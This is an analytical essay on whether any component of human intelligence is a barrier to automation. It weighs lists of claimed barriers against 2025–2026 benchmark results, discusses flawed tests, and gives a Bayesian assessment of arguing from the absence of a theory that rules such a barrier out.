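In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many American jobs computers could take over. They named three bottlenecks to automation: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. When they reassessed these about ten years later, they concluded that generative AI had weakened the creative and social bottlenecks, but that face-to-face interaction and physical work in unpredictable places were still hard to automate.

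A 2021 study by Carla Zoe Cremer, based on interviews with 25 experts, identified 40 limitations of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). She traced the experts' disagreements to five open questions about abstraction, generalization, causal models, planning, and learning by intervening in a real environment.

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, compiled in 2019, collects published arguments about methods already known then, but leaves out arguments about inner states. A more recent list names six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into even smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Its author holds that language models have made no progress on any of them.

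The next table combines the four lists. "Fallen" means that machines do the tasks about as well as people. "Partly fallen" means that they do some of the tasks that well or have come close. "Standing" means that they remain well behind. The points for GPT-5 come from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the results on videos and false answers come from Khoja and Hiscott.

| Claimed barrier | List | Verdict | Evidence from 2025 or 2026 |
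|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and the hierarchical structure of language | Cremer, AI Impacts | Fallen | GPT-5 has full marks for reading and writing |
| Abstract rules and new combinations of concepts | Cremer, AI Impacts | Partly fallen | Gold-medal scores in mathematics olympiads, but only half marks for GPT-5 at finding rules from examples |
| Open-ended question answering | AI Impacts | Partly fallen | GPT-5 has 9 out of 10 for knowledge, but gives false answers to over 30% of a set of very specific questions |
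| Innate knowledge and common sense | AI Impacts | Partly fallen | Full marks for GPT-5 on common sense in words, but the best models barely beat chance at spotting physically impossible videos |
| Causal models | Cremer, AI Impacts | Partly fallen | GPT-6 Astra has 62.7% on games whose workings players must discover |
| Planning | Cremer, recent list | Partly fallen | The same games require long sequences of moves |
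| Generalization and transfer | All but Frey and Osborne | Partly fallen | High scores on hidden games, but gains from training often vanish on other kinds of tasks |
| Learning by intervening | Cremer | Partly fallen | Success in games, not yet in real environments |
| Creative intelligence | Frey and Osborne | Partly fallen | DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply certain matrices |
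| Social intelligence | Frey and Osborne | Partly fallen | GPT-4.5 passed for human in short text conversations |
| Needing more data than anyone can get | AI Impacts | Partly fallen | The available data were enough for reading, writing and mathematics |
| Data efficiency | Recent list | Standing | Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens |
| Learning from video | Recent list | Standing | The same near-chance results on impossible videos |
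| Reliability | Recent list | Standing | GPT-5's false answers |
| Continual learning | Recent list | Standing | GPT-5 has 0 for memory storage |
| Handling objects in cluttered places | Frey and Osborne, AI Impacts | Standing | The winner of a 2025 contest on simulated household tasks scored about 26% |

AlphaEvolve's method multiplies two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier general method, from 1969. This was new and useful, but a narrow kind of creativity. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's study of GPT-4.5, people chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. They picked the machine as the human 73% of the time when researchers had told it to adopt a persona. The conversations were short and only in text, so they don't show that a machine could calm a frightened patient. The 36 trillion training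 tokens compare with fewer than 100 million words that a child hears by about age 13.

Different claims about data get different verdicts. AI Impacts lists the argument that reaching human level will take more data than anyone can obtain. This argument turned out to be false for some abilities, even though the models learn far less efficiently than children. A system can match people at a task even if it needed a hundred thousand times as much practice.

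The table shows progress on some claimed barriers, but not that every barrier soon falls. Newer systems do much better on games that require planning and generalization, so the claim that language models have made no progress on any of the six recent problems is too strong. But continual learning and physical work have remained barriers for years. Some "standing" verdicts depend on tests of 2025 models and may already be out of date.

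Most verdicts are "partly fallen" because the lists rarely specify tasks or a baseline. "Common sense", for example, covers both knowing that a dropped bottle will break and noticing that a ball in a video has passed through a wall. More items would have a clear outcome if the lists had included specific tests from the start.

The claimed barriers that people remember are also a biased sample. Suppose sceptics named 100 barriers in one year and 40 have since fallen. If writers quote only the ten most embarrassing failures, readers will conclude that such claims are always wrong. Claims that were right, such as the one that household robots would be difficult, don't make good anecdotes. People also forget optimists' failed predictions, such as Herbert Simon's in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

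A second bias works in the sceptic's favour. Anyone who writes a new list today will leave out what machines can already do, so at first machines will have done nothing on it. The list will then look like a record of barriers that have survived many attempts, although its author chose the items after seeing which attempts failed. Avoiding both biases would require collecting the lists from a given period before checking any outcomes. The four lists here are not a random sample, although the table includes the items machines have not done as well as those they have.

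### How the tests can mislead

A faulty test could make any of these results wrong. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that companies used for years to advertise their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer measured coding ability well, as the news site The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had checks that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rates the benchmark as "Flawed".

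A model that has already seen a problem may score too high, while a faulty check makes a good model score too low. The 82 faulty problems were about 16% of the set. Failures on them were not evidence of a barrier, because they reflected the examiners' mistakes. Successes may not have been evidence against one either, because they may have come from memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar new ones, since a model that only remembers the answers should then do worse.

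Even a test with no errors may measure one thing in people and another in machines. Psychologists can use a short test of repeating digits because people's scores on it are related to many other abilities. Repeating digits is trivial for a language model that has them as text in its input. Burnell and colleagues call this an issue of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

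The problem can also make machines look worse than they are. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people on visual puzzles from an IQ test called Raven's Progressive Matrices. When the models get the same puzzles as written descriptions, they score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic greatly lowered models' scores. Both findings suggest that the models could work out the rules but had trouble seeing the pictures, and that the low scores are therefore not good evidence that machines can't reason.

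Sceptics can also redefine the ability after a machine succeeds. This is sometimes reasonable, as when Deep Blue's victory by search showed that chess doesn't require human intuition. ARC Prize has replaced its own test twice. But a sceptic who changes the definition should admit that the original claim was false and state what would refute the new one.

### The claim that general intelligence is already here

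In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that by reasonable standards, some AI systems already have general intelligence. They use the common definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They say there is no exact threshold, but people judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving and should judge machines the same way. If they are right, general intelligence does not require anything that machines cannot have.

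Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the commentary and includes objections from readers, many of them philosophers. Tim Maudlin objects that a table listing a good reply to every possible message would produce the right outputs without any intelligence. His objection is about inner states rather than performance, since such a table would automate every ability that people can use through a keyboard.

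Daniel Story's objection does concern performance. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what people can do, but dismiss the requirement that AGI have a body as a bias in favour of humans. They point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. Story answers that if controlling one's movements is one of people's cognitive abilities, a system without it doesn't meet their definition.

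Will Conner raises a similar issue about goals, suggesting that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. That may be true, but some human jobs consist largely of noticing what needs doing, and such an oracle can't do those. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this ability, since players have to work out each game's aim for themselves.

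Another disagreement is about learning. Chen and colleagues compare language models to a chess master who took ten years to reach a level someone else reached in one, but who plays just as well. The comparison works for skills a model already has, but not for tasks it has to learn on the job, where learning slowly or not at all is a failure of performance. GPT-5's score of 0 for memory storage is therefore better evidence against their conclusion than anything about how the model acquired its other skills.

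Part of the dispute is about which definition to use. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human ability tests, on the efficiency of learning new skills, and on DeepMind's levels of AGI did not, and an economic definition gave no clear answer without data on how far machines had replaced workers. One person did all the scoring, and the verdict on learning new skills relied partly on the 24% result on ARC-AGI-2, which later systems have far surpassed. On DeepMind's levels, current systems count as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI, according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*

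Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence requires "almost all" cognitive tasks, so the strongest case against them is that machines still can't do whole groups of tasks, such as anything that takes weeks to learn. If they are wrong for that reason, it would barely support the claim of a barrier, since machines may lack general intelligence only because nobody has finished building the missing parts.

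## What follows from having no theory that rules a component out

Some component abilities, such as continual learning, have not been automated, but no accepted theory or sound proof shows that they cannot be. The argument from absence is a forecast that progress will continue, based on the lack of such a theory or proof and on the record of progress so far.

### Who makes the argument

People tend to make this argument in pieces. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a possible "technical plateau", in which researchers never build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity because the science is too difficult. Against this, they cite the record of progress and the investment behind it. They also argue that AI systems at roughly human level could help design better ones, so each improvement might speed up the next. They consider the objection that intelligence may not be a single quantity,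 so "more intelligent than people" might have no clear meaning. But they don't treat the lack of a theory that identifies a barrier as evidence against a plateau.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, came closer to doing so. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the world was running out of convincing blockers, meaning reasons why very powerful AI won't arrive within a few years, though he allowed that it might take a century. A blocker can be a practical problem, such as a shortage of training data, so his remark covers much more than theories of intelligence.

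In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, from 2022, Aaronson sees "no reason of physics or logic" why superintelligence, or intelligence far above the human level, could never exist. He doesn't know whether anyone will build it, which he considers a question of technology and biology. So he uses the absence of a theory only to argue that superintelligence is possible as far as anyone knows. He also argues that it would be surprising if the human brain were near the limit of what physics allows, because the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited supply of energy all restricted its size, and evolution didn't shape it for algebraic number theory.

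Pinker agrees that it is foolish to declare what technology will never do, but he thinks it is just as foolish to predict advances from imagination while ignoring constraints, costs and benefits. His example is the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people once predicted but nobody sells. It is physically possible, but it would be very hard to make and of doubtful use. This makes it a good counterexample to the inference that we should expect a technology just because no accepted theory rules it out.

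Aaronson replies that much of the disagreement is about timescale. Someone in the nineteenth century could have warned that a single machine for writing documents, playing music and managing money would be extremely hard to build. That would have been good advice for the first computer designers, but a bad argument that no such machine could exist. AI also differs from the vacuum cleaner in that companies badly want it. Pinker answered in 2022 that self-driving cars were still years if not decades from surpassing people, despite enormous investment. Waymo has since reported that its driverless taxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, although this is the company's own analysis and the taxis operate only in selected areas.

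### Two readings of the argument

Suppose a bakery has opened at nine every morning for ten years. You expect it to open tomorrow. A holiday notice on the door would change your mind, but there isn't one.

On the weak reading of the argument from absence, a theory that ruled out a component would be a defeater, like the notice. It would cancel the support that the record of progress gives the forecast. There is no such theory, so that support is unchanged.

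On the strong reading, the missing notice is itself a reason to expect the bakery to open. It is excellent evidence if the baker always puts up a notice before a holiday, but no evidence if she never does.

The weak reading is correct, but it adds no evidence to the trend. If the trend supports a forecast poorly, the lack of a theory contradicting that forecast doesn't make it better supported. A theory of intelligence is also only one of the things that could undermine a forecast. Cappelen and colleagues mention the worry that developers will run out of human-written text and that models will fail to learn from text produced by other models. If that worry were correct, it would undermine a forecast based on past scaling without implying anything about which abilities machines can have.

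A theory can matter without being accepted. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to Penrose's hypothesis about physics that no computer can simulate. They can't also be 95% confident that computers will match people at every task, unless they think computers could do all the tasks without that physics.

### Testing the strong reading

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can measure how much the absence of a theory is worth. Let B be the claim that at least one required component can't be automated, and let N be the fact that no accepted theory establishes this. Let d be the probability that researchers would have established the barrier by now if it were real. Assume for the moment that they would never accept such a theory if there were no barrier. Then

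P(B | N) = P(B)(1 − d) / [P(B)(1 − d) + 1 − P(B)]

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a barrier. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what this person knows, 200 have a barrier and 800 don't. If d is 10%, researchers have established the barrier in 20 of the 200. We can rule out those 20 worlds because researchers have not established a barrier in ours. Of the 980 that remain, 180 have a barrier, so the probability falls from 20% to 180/980, or about 18%.

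If d is 80%, researchers have established the barrier in 160 of the 200 worlds. That leaves 840 worlds where they haven't established one. Of these, 40 have a barrier, so the probability of a barrier falls to about 5%.

| Starting probability of a barrier | If d is 10% | If d is 50% | If d is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 44% |

The strong reading is right that the absence of a theory is evidence, provided d is above zero. But when d is low, an optimist who starts at 20% and a sceptic who starts at 80% will disagree almost as much as before.

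The figures in the table hold only if researchers never accept a false barrier, but they might. After Minsky and Papert proved limits on simple perceptrons, many researchers wrongly concluded that neural networks in general had little future. If the chance of accepting a false barrier were also 10%, researchers would have accepted one in 80 of the 800 worlds with no barrier. The worlds with no accepted theory would then number 180 with a barrier and 720 without, so the probability of a barrier would stay at 20%. The absence of a theory is evidence against a barrier only to the extent that researchers are more likely to accept true barriers than false ones.

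This evidence is also easy to count twice. Most people who give a barrier a 20% chance already know that nobody has established one. If they took that into account when choosing 20%, they shouldn't lower their estimate for it again.

### How likely a discovery would have been by now

Everything therefore depends on d, and d depends on how mature the science of intelligence is. In 1680 no accepted theory ruled out turning lead into gold by chemical means, and Isaac Newton was spending years on alchemy. The barrier was real anyway. Chemists didn't have a workable account of the elements until about a century later, so in 1680 the lack of a theory was almost worthless as evidence. (In 1980 physicists turned a tiny amount of bismuth into gold with a particle accelerator, so the alchemists' problem turned out to be a limit on chemical methods.)

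In a 2025 reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues defended their list of the ways humanity might survive AI by comparing it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. We could list the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but the method is fairly reliable because people understand why guests skip parties. Applied to barriers to automation, the analogy suggests that ruling out every known candidate should reassure us that no barrier exists only if we understand intelligence about as well as we understand why guests skip parties.

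Researchers still disagree about what intelligence is, so they might easily have missed a barrier to automating some part of it. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports on a Santa Fe Institute workshop that asked researchers from many fields to define intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined it as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do", and said that competence at a task is not enough. David Krakauer, whose work on the general factor in AI models came up earlier, was more willing to call a system intelligent for being competent in a narrow domain. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasized having a model of oneself and one's surroundings and applying lessons from one situation to another.

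But d may differ between senses of "cannot". In 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. He needed a definition of computation but no theory of the brain. A logical barrier to intelligence could be similarly easy to find, and people have been looking for one since at least 1961. The failure of their proofs is therefore some evidence against a logical barrier, but much weaker evidence against a barrier that depends on unknown facts about brains or on how much computation a task requires.

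The chance d that the science of intelligence would have found a real barrier by now, if one existed, seems closer to 10% than to 80%. Nobody has measured d, but a defender of the strong reading would have to explain why it would be high in such an unsettled science.

### When several components are required

So far, B has covered all the components together. Someone might prefer to estimate the risk for each component and then combine the results. Suppose general intelligence requires ten components, and each has a 5% chance of being impossible to automate. If these risks are independent, the chance that none of the ten is a barrier is

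0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If someone is 95% confident that each of ten components can be automated, and the risks are independent, the chance that all ten can be automated is about 60%. If the risks are fully correlated, so that either all ten can be automated or none can, the chance is 95%.

The components' risks are probably partly shared and partly independent. In the middle column of this table, half of each component's risk comes from a cause that would affect all ten, and the other half is independent.

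| Risk for each of ten components | Chance of no barrier if risks are independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 20% | 11% | 28% | 80% |

If Penrose's hypothesis is right, the same missing physics could affect every ability that depends on understanding. A problem with learning from touch would affect far fewer components. Anyone who multiplies the ten risks as if they were independent assumes that the reasons for doubt have nothing in common.

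Cappelen and colleagues face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity, and they solve it with conditional probabilities. They multiply the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that humanity fails to ban the research, given no plateau, and continue in the same way through two further safeguards. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. For components, we would need to estimate how likely planning is to be a barrier given that continual learning isn't one. This probability may be lower than the original 5%, since the two abilities could depend on some of the same mechanisms.

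Their sample figures for a technical plateau range from 5% to 90%. These figures are illustrative and also cover the possibility that the science is merely too hard, so they are not estimates of how likely an absolute barrier is.

The estimate also depends on how many components a theory lists, which is a problem because dividing an ability into finer parts on paper can't make it harder to automate. If each component independently has a 5% risk of being a barrier, the chance of no barrier is about 44% for the 16 broad abilities of CHC theory but only about 0.05% for Guilford's 150 components. If we split each component in two, we also have to reduce the risk for each part or treat the risks as correlated.

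The absence of a theory also affects these estimates. If d is 10% for each component, a 5% risk that a component is a barrier falls to about 4.5%, and the chance that none of ten independent components is a barrier rises only from 60% to 63%. If d is 80%, the risk falls to about 1% and the chance rises to 90%.

### No theory supports full automation either

A sceptic can point out that no accepted theory shows that machines can have every component either. Newell and Simon's hypothesis that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence would imply this if true, but nobody has established it.

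Bayes' rule applies in the same way to the absence of a theory establishing a barrier and the absence of one showing that there is none. Suppose again that researchers would have had a 10% chance of establishing a real barrier, and the same chance of establishing that there was no barrier if none existed. Of the 1,000 worlds, 180 with a barrier and 720 without one would then have no accepted theory in either direction. The probability of a barrier is still 20%, so the lack of a theory doesn't support the strong reading. It would do so only if a real barrier would have been easier to establish than its absence.

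This objection does not affect the weak reading, which never relied on a theory. Engineers can also show that a machine can have an ability by building one that has it, whereas showing that no machine can have it requires a theory or proof.

In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (*American Scientist*, 2019), the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis make roughly the reverse of the argument from absence. They note that there is no scientific definition of intelligence, and instead rank machines by what they can learn. Simple automation is at the bottom, creative AI is near the top, and the last level is for machines that think, reason and are self-aware. They found no working machines at the top two levels and drew the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable. But the empty levels show only that nobody had built such machines by 2019, which doesn't establish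 what later machines will be able to learn.

The missing theory can be the basis for a more modest argument against optimists. *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that researchers cannot explain mathematically why their neural networks work so well, whereas physicists have a precise theory of electrons. It concludes that expert forecasts of AGI deserve less trust, because they may be based on little more than watching the field advance quickly.

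One commenter replied that if lacking a theory makes experts less reliable, having one should make them more reliable. Fifty years ago, symbolic AI researchers understood their programs much better than today's researchers understand neural networks, but trusting their forecasts would have been a mistake. Another commenter said that the point also applies to sceptics, because someone who can't explain deep learning can't be sure that it is missing something essential. This seems right, because ignorance is a reason to consider a wide range of dates, both early and late, and so doesn't favour the sceptic.

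### Whether a theory has to come first

A stronger objection is that nobody can build general intelligence without first understanding it. If so, lacking a theory would be a reason to expect progress to stop.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued for a view of this kind in 2011, in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would vastly exceed human intelligence by 2045. Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware would keep getting faster, but thought that the necessary software would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected this understanding to come slowly because scientists who learn more about a natural system usually find more details to explain, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

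Kurzweil answered that the brain's basic design can't be unmanageably complex, because it has to come from the genome. The genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, which would fill roughly 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetitive, and he estimated that it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half concerning the brain, which would make the brain's design no larger than a big computer program.

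This is a useful upper limit on the amount of inherited information, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to find. There are 2²⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 25 million bytes. A short description can also be hard to use, since the genome needs living cells and years of development to produce a brain.

The history of technology is a better reply to Allen and Greaves. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the beginnings of a theory of heat engines until 1824. Other inventions did depend on theory. Physicists had to discover nuclear fission and work out how a chain reaction could sustain itself before they built the first reactor in 1942. So theory isn't always necessary, and the question is whether AI is more like the steam engine or the nuclear reactor.

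So far AI looks more like the steam engine, and Nguyen calls much of its experimentation "alchemical". Alchemy also shows the limits of trial and error. While trying to make gold, the alchemist Johann Böttger helped discover how to make fine porcelain in 1708, a secret Europeans had sought for generations. Trial and error can produce valuable results that nobody understands, but it could not have produced gold in his furnace.

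Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, requires less than Allen and Greaves do. He thinks general intelligence may be achievable, but only with inventions and discoveries that nobody has made yet and are hard to predict. He argues that today's models succeed because people do the difficult work. People choose the problem, the training data, the network's layers and connections, the measure of success and often the wording of the question, and the machine only adjusts its connection strengths.

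Roitblat discusses a 2024 study that compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could use the model. The researchers had spent a long time refining the model's instructions, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the instructions caused the difference in diagnostic success and that the people who wrote them supplied the intelligence.

Roitblat's main example of what models lack is insight, as in the puzzle of the mutilated checkerboard. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover a board of 64 squares after two opposite corners are cut off. Trying arrangements one at a time would take very long. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Roitblat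 says that no step-by-step procedure can solve insight problems in general, and that current models can only repeat insights that people have already published.

Later results count against that last claim. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants often need this kind of trick. Engineers have also automated some of the work on Roitblat's list of human contributions, and by 2017 programs could design network layers and connections for particular tasks. His broader point is still plausible. If a machine needs people to turn every messy situation into a well-defined problem, it hasn't automated all of problem solving, and benchmarks that supply well-defined problems don't test for that missing ability.

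He also warns that inferring a system's method from its success is a fallacy. A machine that passes a test may have used a general method or one that works only on that test. This difference doesn't matter for deciding whether the machine can do the task, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the machine will be able to do next, and the argument from absence is such a prediction.

### Whether past progress points towards general intelligence

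The argument from absence depends on the assumption that improvement at some tasks is progress towards doing all of them. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards reaching the moon. Climbing takes the monkey higher, but no improvement in its climbing will get it to the moon.

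Millhouse and colleagues summarize a talk in which Mitchell made a similar criticism. She listed five fallacies about AI. The first is assuming that narrow and general AI lie on a continuum. Advances in chess, for example, may not carry over to the intelligence people use in everyday life.

Calling an inference a fallacy doesn't show that its conclusion is false. To find out whether current AI research is leading toward general intelligence, we can check whether improvements extend to abilities that developers weren't working on. The evidence is mixed. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, as an earlier model had, even though its total score was more than twice as high.

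Some work also counts as progress toward AGI even if today's systems are the wrong kind. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a commenter pointed out that AGI would need cheap and powerful chips, fast communication between them, and tools for managing huge computations. All of these have improved enormously since the 1950s, so people are closer to AGI even on the extreme assumption that they are no closer to finding its algorithms.

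Optimists often add that sceptics have been wrong before. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but deny that it predicts the next success. Neural-network researchers were told for decades that their methods would never work, and then they proved the critics wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think these researchers learned from this to dismiss every new doubt as an uninformed outsider's mistake.

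According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the remaining problems are often different in kind. Recognizing an object in a photograph has a clear right answer. Predicting whether someone will commit a crime or do well in a job is different, and elaborate AI systems can barely beat simple statistical formulas at it. A team of data scientists working on car loans struggled even to decide what their system should predict. Many obstacles are also partly social, and a system that does well in a laboratory may still fail in a hospital, where a single error can be catastrophic.

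These are good reasons to distrust a simple extrapolation, but some of the examples don't suggest a barrier to automation. If people can't predict crime accurately either, a machine doesn't have to do so to match them. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote before ChatGPT, and described successes in language as limited to narrow tasks with clear answers. Language models have since become useful for a much wider range of work. The remaining criticism is that success on one kind of problem is weaker evidence about another kind than about more problems of the same kind.

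Another reason for caution is that researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. Suppose sceptics have named 100 barriers and exactly 5 are real. At the start, a barrier chosen at random has a 5% chance of being real. After machines have overcome 40, 5 of the remaining 60 are real, or about 8%. After they have overcome 90, half of the remaining 10 are. If we knew the number of real barriers in advance, each success would make every remaining barrier more likely to be real. But we don't know the number, and repeated successes also suggest that it is small. These effects work against each other, so a long record of overcoming barriers is weaker evidence that machines will overcome the last few than it seems.

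### What "progress will continue" leaves open

Even if the argument from absence succeeds, it shows only that progress will continue. People often take this to mean that machines will eventually have every component ability, or that they will have them all soon.

Continued progress in some abilities does not show that a program will gain others. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, in an update from June 2026, points out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, with no sign of a plateau. Yet nobody expects Stockfish to start writing novels. The update describes a school of thought on which language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that matter. This view is compatible with continued progress in the abilities where models are improving.

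The difference between "every component" and "soon" also depends on how many components are still missing. Suppose there are ten, none of them is a barrier, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of being automated if it hasn't been already. Any given component then has about a 65% chance of being automated within ten years. The chance that all ten will be is only

(1 − 0.9¹⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.014

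or 1.4%. After fifty years it is about 95%. So someone can believe that no barrier exists, that progress will be steady, and that general intelligence will almost certainly not arrive within a decade. If a single discovery could unlock several components at once, the wait could be much shorter.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, over which even very slow discovery might be enough. Their argument supports a forecast for the next ten years much less, because over that period it matters whether a missing method takes two years to find or forty.
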